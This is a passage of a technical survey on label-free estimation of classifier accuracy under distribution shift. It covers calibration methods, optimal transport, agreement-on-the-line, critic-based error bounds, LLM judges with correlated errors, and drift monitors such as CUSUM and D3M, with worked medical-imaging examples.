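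Białek and colleagues, who work for the monitoring company NannyML, tested M-CBPE on American census data. They trained models on records from 2015, calibrated the estimators on 2016 and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. The test covered 603 combinations of model and dataset, divided into 34,953 batches of 2,000 people. M-CBPE estimated accuracy, F1 and AUROC better than the other methods they tested, including ATC and DoC.

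More complex methods don't always give better estimates, however. In experiments with synthetic data under covariate shift, Kivimäki and colleagues found that plain average confidence beat other estimators in many cases, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

### Calibrating each class separately

Temperature scaling, DoC and ATC apply the same correction to every class. If some classes are much rarer than others, a classifier tends to be overconfident when it chooses a common class and underconfident when it chooses a rare one. These errors can cancel out in the source data and then stop canceling out when the mix of predicted classes changes.

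Suppose a classifier calls 800 of 1,000 source images normal, with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy. It calls the other 200 pneumonia, with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 88%, so the classifier seems to need no correction. At a new hospital, it calls half of the images pneumonia. If the confidence and accuracy of each answer stay the same, average confidence falls to 77.5%, but accuracy falls only to 85%.

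Class-wise calibration corrects each kind of answer separately. In the class-wise version of DoC, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat q_i=q_i-d_{\hat y_i},$$

where $d_j$ is average confidence minus accuracy among the source images that the classifier assigned to class $j$. Here the method subtracts 5 points from each "normal" and adds 20 to each "pneumonia", which gives the correct estimate of 85%. Class-wise versions of temperature scaling and ATC use a separate temperature or threshold for each class.

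*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) builds these corrections into a tool called MOVAL and tests it in 6,572 test settings across six tasks. Three of the tasks are classifying images, and the other three are outlining organs or lesions in MRI scans.

The classification tasks used 197 shifted test sets. Most were blurred, noisy or otherwise altered versions of two photograph collections, and seven were collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions. Uncorrected average confidence differed from accuracy by 33 and 47 points on the two photograph collections and by 21 on skin lesions. The two photograph classifiers were trained on deliberately unbalanced data, with some classes 100 times as common as others, which probably made their gaps between confidence and accuracy larger.

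Across the three classification tasks and several ways of measuring confidence, class-wise thresholds lowered ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. After temperature scaling, they lowered it from 4.5 to 2.9 points. Class-wise calibration reduced DoC's error less, from 10.4 to 9.8 points.

MOVAL's final version averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods. Its average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. On skin lesions, its error was 3.9 points. Part of its advantage over the existing methods may come from the choice of methods, since the researchers used different combinations for different tasks and measures.

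MOVAL estimated other measures less well than it estimated accuracy. In the classification tasks, its F1 estimates were off by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 20.6 for the best existing method, and its estimates of precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) were off by 24.1. It was better at estimating F1 for outlines, which measures how well the outlined region overlaps the true one. Its average error there was 3.4 points for heart scans and 7.7 for brain and prostate scans, about half that of the best existing methods.

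Class-wise calibration also does not fully correct for changes in class frequency. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes of one photograph collection, it lowered the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site. They warn that calibration may not carry over when a more severe shift changes the relationship between confidence and correctness.

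### Using the mix of answers

In the faint X-ray example, the problem is visible in the classifier's predictions but not in its confidence. Half of the patients in the source data had pneumonia, but the classifier now finds none. Lu and colleagues call the gap between the mix of predicted classes and the true mix "pseudo-label shift". In their experiments, average confidence predicted accuracy less well when this gap was larger.

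The gap also sets a minimum for the error rate. If a classifier never predicts "pneumonia" and half the patients have it, at least half its predictions are wrong.

The true mix is unknown without labels, so Lu and colleagues assume that it is the same as in the source data. Their method, **confidence optimal transport** (COT), assigns a class $a(i)$ to every target case so that the totals match the source proportions. Among all such assignments, it chooses the one that agrees best with the classifier's probabilities. The estimated error rate is

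$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{COT}}=\min_a\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(1-p_{i,a(i)}\bigr).$$

If each case could keep its most probable class, this formula would give the same result as average confidence. The fixed totals can only raise the estimated error, so COT never predicts higher accuracy than average confidence does.

COT must assign "pneumonia" to five of the ten faint X-rays. It picks the five with the lowest confidence in "normal", because this minimizes the total distance between the model's confidences and the assigned labels. The distances for those five are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.70, and the other five add 0.11 together, for a total of 4.45. Dividing by ten images gives an estimated error rate of 44.5%, or an estimated accuracy of 55.5%. The true accuracy is 50%, and the other methods estimated 87% to 92%.

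COT still estimates 55.5% accuracy if the images come from a clinic where all ten patients are healthy, although every answer is then correct. If the classifier calls half of the grainy images pneumonia, the mix of predictions looks normal, and COT gives the same estimate as average confidence, 78.9%, when the true accuracy is 60%. A variant called COTT uses a threshold on the costs instead of their average, and sets it on source data as ATC does.

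*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on a coastal radar in Yantai, China. Its detectors must distinguish objects such as buoys and ships from echoes off the waves, which change with the weather. The researchers had 71 recordings from three days in November 2022. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70.

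The researchers grouped the results by true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that the many easy recordings didn't hide failures on the hard ones. When detectors only had to decide whether an object was present, average confidence was off by 32 points, DoC by 31 and ATC by 27. The researchers' own methods, which make the same calculations as COT and COTT, were off by 3.8 and 2.2 points. With five classes, average confidence was off by 38 points, ATC by about 32, and the researchers' methods by 9.5 and 6.2.

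The confidence methods did worst when the detectors made the most errors, which is when an operator most needs a warning. The test suited COT, however, because the radar stayed in one place and watched the same buoys, so the proportions of the classes probably changed little. The results are less informative about places where those proportions change along with the conditions.

The **nuclear norm** also combines confidence with the spread of answers, but it does so without using the source proportions. The classifier's probabilities for $n$ cases and $k$ classes form a table $P$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns. The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each of several independent directions. The score is

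$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With ten classes and many cases, the score is 1 if the classifier is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally. It falls to 0.32 if the classifier is still certain but always chooses the same class, and to 0.10 if it gives every class the same probability in every case.

To convert the score into an estimate of accuracy, a user fits a line relating the two across several labelled test sets on which the model's accuracy differs. The user can create these sets without new labelling by altering labelled source images, since a blurred photograph of a dog still has the label "dog".

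Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested how well such lines fit for 12 scores and 16 combinations of model and image collection. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. The scores differed much more in the worst cases. With one network on altered ImageNet photographs, $R^2$ fell to 0.41 for ATC and 0.54 for average confidence but stayed at 0.97 for the nuclear norm. $R^2$ measures how closely a score follows accuracy and doesn't give the error in percentage points.

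The nuclear norm's advantage depends on the target data having reasonably balanced classes. When the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable. COT assumed equal class sizes in those tests. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank different models by accuracy on the same unlabelled data, which could help a hospital choose between them. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. For 45 models that detect tumours in tissue slides, the correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm, 0.19 for average confidence and 0.11 for ATC. Choosing the most confident of these models would have been little better than choosing at random.

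### How the methods compare

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on 18 collections of shifted test images, using several networks at different stages of training. They also added their own method, FRAP, which blends the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and text. FRAP therefore uses outside knowledge as well as the classifier's own signals. The version of importance weighting in this comparison groups cases by confidence and reweights the groups.

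| Method | Average error (points) | Best collection | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| DoC | 12.7 | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| COT | 7.7 | 2.7 | 13.9 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

Each figure for a collection is itself an average over several test sets and models, so individual estimates can be further off.

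The best method varies by dataset. On handwritten digits in the 2026 study, average confidence was off by 2.0 points, ATC by 10.3, FRAP by 12.4 and COTT by 13.8. Garg and colleagues had found the reverse on digits in 2022, with average confidence off by 14.8 points and ATC by 2.4. On altered versions of a dataset of small photographs, ATC was off by 4.3 points in the 2022 study and 14.1 in the 2026 one. The two studies used different networks, and the later one included models from earlier stages of training.

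A published ranking is therefore a weak guide to which method will work for a particular model. A team can test the methods on altered copies of its own labelled data, but the results may not carry over to other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues tried this with DoC, using labelled images of familiar types of object to learn how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. On new types of object, this reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still higher than ATC's 10.2 points without fitting.

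## What does disagreement between models reveal about their errors?

If two classifiers give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements is therefore a minimum for their combined number of errors, which could be higher because both may be wrong when they agree.

Suppose a hospital runs two classifiers on 1,000 X-rays and they disagree on 120. Together they have made at least 120 errors, so their average error rate is at least 6%. This lower bound holds under any distribution shift and needs no labels. It doesn't show which classifier is worse, though, and the 880 answers on which they agree could all be wrong. Estimating the error rate from disagreement, or putting an upper limit on it, requires an assumption about how often the models make the same mistake.

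### When the disagreement rate matches the error rate

If two models each have an error rate of $\varepsilon$, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, if they never err on the same input. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate between two neural networks is often close to $\varepsilon$. They trained networks of the same design on the same labelled photographs, changing only the networks' random starting values or the order of the images. In one experiment, networks with different starting values were wrong on 33.7% of new images and disagreed on 30.7%. For networks trained on different images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

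Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. On an X-ray that 80% of the networks call pneumonia, two networks picked at random disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$. If the group is calibrated, 80% of the patients with such X-rays do have pneumonia. A random network misses 20% of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 80% of those without it, so its error rate is $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32\%$. For any other share $q$, both rates are $2q(1-q)$, so they are also equal across all the X-rays.

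Shared errors break this calibration condition. If all the networks classify a faint X-ray as normal, calibration requires that it is normal. If the patient has pneumonia, every network is wrong but the disagreement rate is zero.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the group's own probabilities. It is therefore another form of confidence estimate, with the same weakness under distribution shift. Kirsch and Gal also call the argument circular, because checking calibration on the target data requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. When Kirsch and Gal tested a group of 25 networks, calibration was worse on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, and it got worse on both as disagreement rose.

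Disagreement between models can still be informative about their errors when the data shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other styles. The disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate for many pairs of training and test styles. But even for networks pretrained on a large image collection, the rates did not match for three pairs, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider comparison on ten shifts, in which error estimates taken directly from disagreement were off by 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points.

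### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues get better estimates from how agreement changes between source and target data. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' accuracy on target data against their accuracy on source data. For many shifts, the points fall almost on a straight line, but drawing that line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues instead plotted the agreement between pairs of models, which doesn't require them. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

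The lines are straight only after a transformation called the probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$. It converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the relationship for both agreement and accuracy is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source})+b.$$

Suppose a hospital has three classifiers, A, B and C. It knows everything in this table except the last three target figures, which it wants to estimate.

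| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 90% | 76.6% |
| A and C agree | 85% | 70.2% |
| B and C agree | 80% | 64.6% |
| **Accuracy of A** | 92% | **79.5%** |
| **Accuracy of B** | 88% | **73.9%** |
| **Accuracy of C** | 82% | **66.7%** |

The source agreements have probits of 1.28, 1.04 and 0.84, and the target agreements have probits of 0.73, 0.53 and 0.37. A line through these three points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. Classifier A's source accuracy of 92% has a probit of 1.405, so its predicted target probit is $0.8\times1.405-0.3=0.824$. Converting this back gives an estimated target accuracy of 79.5%.

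This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the target data, and it needs at least three models. On eight shifts where the line fitted well, ALine-D was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points and ATC by 0.7 to 4.4. ATC's estimates were worst for models with low target accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well on accurate and inaccurate models.

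A poor linear fit also warns that the accuracy estimates may be unreliable, a warning most confidence methods don't give. On slides of tumour tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, the agreements were scattered around the line, with an $R^2$ of 0.23 and 0.42 respectively, compared with at least 0.97 on the shifts where the linear relationship held. ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by about 5 points on both, and ATC's by about 12.

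However, a good linear fit doesn't guarantee a good accuracy estimate. On one re-collected set of photographs, agreement and accuracy each fit a line nearly perfectly, but the slopes differed (0.84 and 0.77), and ALine-D's estimate was off by 3.9 points. Concept shift can cause larger errors because it can lower every classifier's accuracy without moving the agreement line.

Shared errors are less of a problem for this method than for using disagreement directly. Models that share errors agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, but if they do so on both source and target data, the line can still have the right slope and intercept. The method goes wrong when the models' errors are more alike on the target data than on the source data.

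Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks, which few hospitals could train, but the method also worked with copies of a single network saved at different points in its training, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image collections. It doesn't carry over to older types of model such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which the agreement and accuracy lines did not match.

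### Foundation models need the right kind of variety

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Fine-tuning is often light, so two copies fine-tuned from the same base model may keep most of the same errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether such copies differ enough for the method to work.

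The study varied the copies in three ways. Some started with different random values in the "head", the last layer, which turns the base model's internal features into an answer. Some were trained on the examples in a different order, and others on different subsets of the examples. Only randomizing the head reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The other copies agreed almost as often on target data as on source data, even though their accuracy had fallen, so the method underestimated the drop in accuracy.

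The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. For example, an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

| Source of variety | Altered photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subsets | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

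Copies of different base models can work too. In the study, eleven fine-tuned language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families all fell on the same line. With a mix of base models and random heads, ALine-D's relative error on four sets of reading questions was 1.6% to 6.3%, compared with 4.0% to 24.4% for ATC. On images of household objects in different styles, where the ensemble consisted of heads on a single base model, ALine-D's error was 12.7% to 17.8%. These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreement line fitted poorly.

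The method was unreliable when the researchers used different foundation models without fine-tuning, which is how most people use a chatbot. The largest language models in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the main tests didn't include long written answers.

### An upper bound from a trained critic

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be far too optimistic about a particular hospital. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) therefore look for an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data as much as possible.

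Let $D_s(h,c)$ and $D_t(h,c)$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which classifier $h$ and critic $c$ disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,c)=D_t(h,c)-D_s(h,c).$$

An error is a disagreement with the correct answer. If $y^*$ is the rule that gives the correct answers, the classifier's target error is therefore exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without target labels, but the true rule wasn't chosen to make this particular classifier look bad, whereas the critic was. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one, $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,c)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

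$$\text{Error}_t\le\text{Error}_s+\Delta(h,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_sn_t}},$$

where the error and discrepancy on the right are measured on $n_s$ source and $n_t$ target examples, and the last term allows for chance.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%, and its critic disagrees with it on 4% of source images and 29% of target images. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 5,000 images of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the allowance for chance is 4.8 points. The target error is then at most 39.8%, so accuracy is at least 60.2%.

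The critic has to be simple, because a critic that could answer in any way at all would disagree with the classifier on every unfamiliar image and make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear model that works from either the network's internal features or its final raw scores. They tested it on shifts from 11 image datasets, alongside the main confidence methods. These are the results for networks trained without a technique called domain-adversarial training:

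| Method | Average gap from true accuracy (points) | How often it did not overestimate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic, features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic, raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic, raw scores, no allowance for chance | 8.3 | 76% |

The bound is very reliable in these tests, but on average it is 15 or 28 points below the actual accuracy. It may help a hospital check whether accuracy is above 60%, but it won't help it detect a 5-point decline.

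Domain-adversarial training gives source and target images similar features in the network, so it is hard for the critic to agree with the network on source images while disagreeing on target images. For networks trained this way, the bound from raw scores held only 75% of the time. Something similar could happen by accident if a network gives a faint X-ray of pneumonia the same features as a healthy X-ray in the source data, because no critic that uses those features can treat the two differently. The bound can also fail under concept shift, since the source and target images may not differ in a way the critic can use.

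The critic's training also has a flaw. Counting disagreements gives a yes-or-no result for each image, which standard training methods can't optimise, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove that existing surrogates are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. This means that even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, optimising the surrogate may not give the largest discrepancy, so the bound can be too low.

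The best possible critic disagrees on every kind of image that is more common in the target data than in the source data, because disagreeing gains it more on the target data than it loses on the source data. Under Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate with ten classes, the optimal critic still agrees on any kind of image that is at least 56% as common in the source data as in the target data. Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for the target images, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer, and prove that it removes this inconsistency.

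They then repeated the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them and made the bounds more reliable. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than it should have when $\delta$ was small. Better training can't make the bound reliable where its assumption is false. Disagreement can also serve as an alarm without giving a bound, as in the monitor D3M.

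### What a pattern of verdicts rules out

Language models are increasingly used as judges, which grade the work of other language models. A judge usually picks from a short list of verdicts, which makes it a classifier, and its accuracy is often unknown. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which accuracies are possible given the judges' verdicts, without assuming anything about how the judges make errors.

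Suppose a judge reads ten answers and calls four good and six bad. A possible evaluation of the judge consists of three counts: how many answers are truly good, how many of those it got right, and how many of the bad ones it got right. Ten answers allow 286 such evaluations, but only 35 fit the verdicts, because zero to four of the "good" verdicts and zero to six of the "bad" ones may be right ($5\times7=35$). For example, if seven answers were good, the judge made at least three errors.

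The same reasoning can show that several judges can't all meet a required standard. Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which judges decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The people who created the test preferred the first chatbot 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The language model GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the humans and GPT-4 can't both be right on more than 46% of each type of comparison.

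That threshold is too low, because both judges could be right on at least two-thirds of each type if the correct verdicts were 6 for the first chatbot, 15 for the second and 4 ties. The authors could have 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4 right, and GPT-4 could have 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4. But the counts rule out both judges being right on more than two-thirds of every type. That would require at most 5 correct verdicts for the first chatbot, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times, and by the same logic at most 14 for the second and 4 ties. Those add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons.

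An alarm based on this logic can show that some judge has failed but not which one. As Corrada-Emmanuel notes, it can never detect judges that agree on a wrong answer.

Getting an actual error rate from agreement takes a further assumption. For yes-or-no questions, let $a_{ij}$ be the share on which judges $i$ and $j$ agree, $e_i$ and $e_j$ their error rates, and $e_{ij}$ the share on which both are wrong. Then

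$$a_{ij}=1-e_i-e_j+2e_{ij}.$$

These relations are called agreement equations, after work by Emmanouil Platanios and others. Three judges give three equations but six unknowns. If the judges err independently, then $e_{ij}=e_ie_j$, which leaves three unknowns. For example, if every pair agrees on 82% of questions and the judges do better than guessing, each has an error rate of 10%.

Now suppose these judges also all give the same wrong answer on a further tenth of the questions. Each judge's true error rate rises to 19%, but agreement also rises, to 83.8%, so the error rate estimated from the equations falls to 8.9%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general equations but calls the solution for independent judges flawed. That solution contains a square root, so it can produce an irrational number, whereas a real error rate on a finite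 test is always a ratio of two whole numbers.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical links between different questions. If one classifier labels an X-ray normal and another detects pneumonia in it, at least one of them is wrong. On four real datasets, the resulting accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values. These links can expose an error that two copies of the same classifier would share, but only if the error leads to a contradiction.

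### How often language models share errors

Using models from different companies does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

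Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Comparing two accurate models is therefore less likely to reveal their remaining errors than comparing two weaker ones.

More recent results also show that models' errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas the paper puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

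Shared errors also distort the results when one model's answers stand in for the missing labels. Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge model's answers. If a model and the judge made the same mistake, it counted as correct, so models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low, because the judge marked some of their correct answers wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using labelled data to measure this distortion for each pairing of judge and model.

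## How can a monitor tell a harmful change from a harmless one?

A change in the inputs lowers accuracy only if it brings more inputs that the model gets wrong. Under covariate shift, the change in the error rate is

$$\text{Error}_t-\text{Error}_s=\sum_x\bigl[p_t(x)-p_s(x)\bigr]\,e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the probability that the model is wrong on input $x$. A test that compares only the inputs measures the difference in brackets and ignores $e(x)$.

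Suppose grainy images go from 10% to 40% of a hospital's X-rays. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of both grainy and clear images, its error rate stays at 10%. If it is wrong on 30% of grainy images and 10% of clear ones, its error rate rises from 12% to 18%. A test on the images alone gives the same result in both cases. To detect harm, a monitor needs a stand-in for $e(x)$, such as low confidence, disagreement between models or a second model's prediction of the error.

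### Tests on the inputs

Many monitors only check for changes in the data, as Naveed and colleagues note. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares one numerical property, such as brightness, in two sets of images. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of images below that level in each set. Its result is the largest difference between the two shares. With $n$ images in each set and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.136 for 200 images and 0.014 for 20,000. A new scanner setting that causes a difference of 0.05 will usually go unnoticed with 200 images and almost always trigger an alarm with 20,000, whether or not it affects accuracy.

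*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that drift detection depended on sample size in X-rays taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. *McUDI* (2024) applied the KS test to models that predict failures of computing jobs and disks. On the job data, the test flagged 90% of the batches that contained drift, but it also flagged nearly all the batches that didn't. Counting the changed input features was no better, since some stable batches had more of them than drifting ones.

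Badea and colleagues built changes that are harmless by construction. Their chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into 1,024 numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into 18 scores. With so many more features than scores, the features can change in ways that cancel out. If $W$ holds the last layer's weights, $b$ its constants and $h$ the features, then for any change $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$,

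$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b,$$

so every score stays the same. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm for all six changes of this kind. A monitor that compared scores raised none.

Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and ran two classifiers on each version. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. The researchers measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a disease and the truth (1 if present, 0 if absent). Three signals computed from the classifiers' scores or probabilities predicted the rise in the Brier score better than two simple baselines, but no feature signal did. However, a feature signal best predicted how much worse the classifiers became at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, so the right signal depends on which kind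 of performance a hospital wants to protect.

Feature monitors can also miss harmful changes. In a test with two other networks, Badea and colleagues made six changes designed to move the scores. The feature monitor raised no alarm for any of them, although the larger changes worsened the Brier score.

### Classical drift detectors

Older drift detectors process a stream of numbers one at a time. Some need labels because they track the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) computes the error rate $p_i$ after $i$ cases and its standard deviation $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores both values from the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored error rate by two stored standard deviations, and a drift alarm at three. If the stored error rate is 10% over 1,000 cases, the warning comes when the sum reaches 11.9% and the alarm when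 it reaches 12.8%. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes how such detectors monitor more closely after a warning and retrain the model on recent data after an alarm.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can watch any stream of numbers. To detect a fall in confidence, it updates a running total $G$ after each case:

$$G_t=\max\bigl(0,\;G_{t-1}+\mu-k-q_t\bigr),$$

where $q_t$ is the new confidence score, $\mu$ is the normal average and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when $G$ passes a threshold. Suppose the normal average is 0.88, the allowance 0.02 and the threshold 3. If average confidence falls to 0.80, each X-ray adds about 0.06, so the alarm comes after about 50 X-rays. If accuracy has fallen by 10 points, those 50 X-rays include about five extra mistakes.

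ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values that grows while the values stay similar. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part. When their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part.

CUSUM and ADWIN detect harm only if the data they monitor reflects it. If they monitor image brightness, they detect changes in brightness, harmful or not. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) ran both without labels, but had to generate substitute labels for detectors that track errors. An error rate measured this way is inaccurate where the substitute labels are wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without real labels, a detector can find only drift that changes the inputs, whether or not the correct answers also change.

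### Changes in the distribution of confidence

A confidence monitor compares the scores in a recent window with those from a stable reference period. The KS test works here too. In this hypothetical case, each column shows the share of X-rays with confidence below a given level. As in the earlier example, the grainy images lower the classifier's confidence and the faint ones wrongly raise it.

| Confidence below | Stable reference | 200 grainy images | 200 faint images |
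|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| **Largest gap** | | **18 points** | **15 points** |

Engineers can set the threshold by comparing many stable batches of 200 with the reference and choosing the gap that only 5% of them exceed, say 10 points. Real past batches are better than random draws from a pool because they include ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends. With a 10-point threshold, both the grainy and the faint images trigger an alarm.

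However, a batch of unusually easy X-rays could produce the same scores as the faint images and cause a false alarm. Raising an alarm only when confidence falls would prevent this, but engineers would then miss the faint images. They would also miss a pure concept shift, which leaves confidence unchanged. Even a monitor that works must fill its window first, and if accuracy has fallen by 10 points, the model makes 20 extra mistakes in a window of 200.

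*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 14 shifts in data such as census records, tumour slides and product reviews. It counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The models were TabPFN and TabICL, which classify rows of tabular data from labelled examples without retraining for each task. All the monitors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. The table shows each monitor's average alarm rate over the seven harmful shifts and over the seven harmless ones.

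| What the monitor measures | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in feature distributions (deep-kernel MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Distance to the nearest source cases | 86% | 86% |
| Distance to typical members of each class (relative Mahalanobis) | 65% | 39% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |

The confidence monitor separated harmful from harmless shifts better than the first two feature measures did, but it still raised an alarm on more than half of the harmless batches. On one set of census records, it raised an alarm every time even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

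### D3M: disagreement as an alarm

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed D3M, which stands for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It checks whether slightly different versions of a model, all plausible given the training data, disagree more on new data than on source data. It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** Developers train the model with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the raw scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores. The model's official answer comes from the average over this distribution.
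2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of source inputs that the model didn't train on. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the official answers. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the result is higher than 90% of the calibration results.

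For example, if the maximum number of disagreements is below 12 in 90% of the calibration batches of 50, a maximum of 15 in a new batch triggers an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data after calibration, which matters when those data are confidential patient records.

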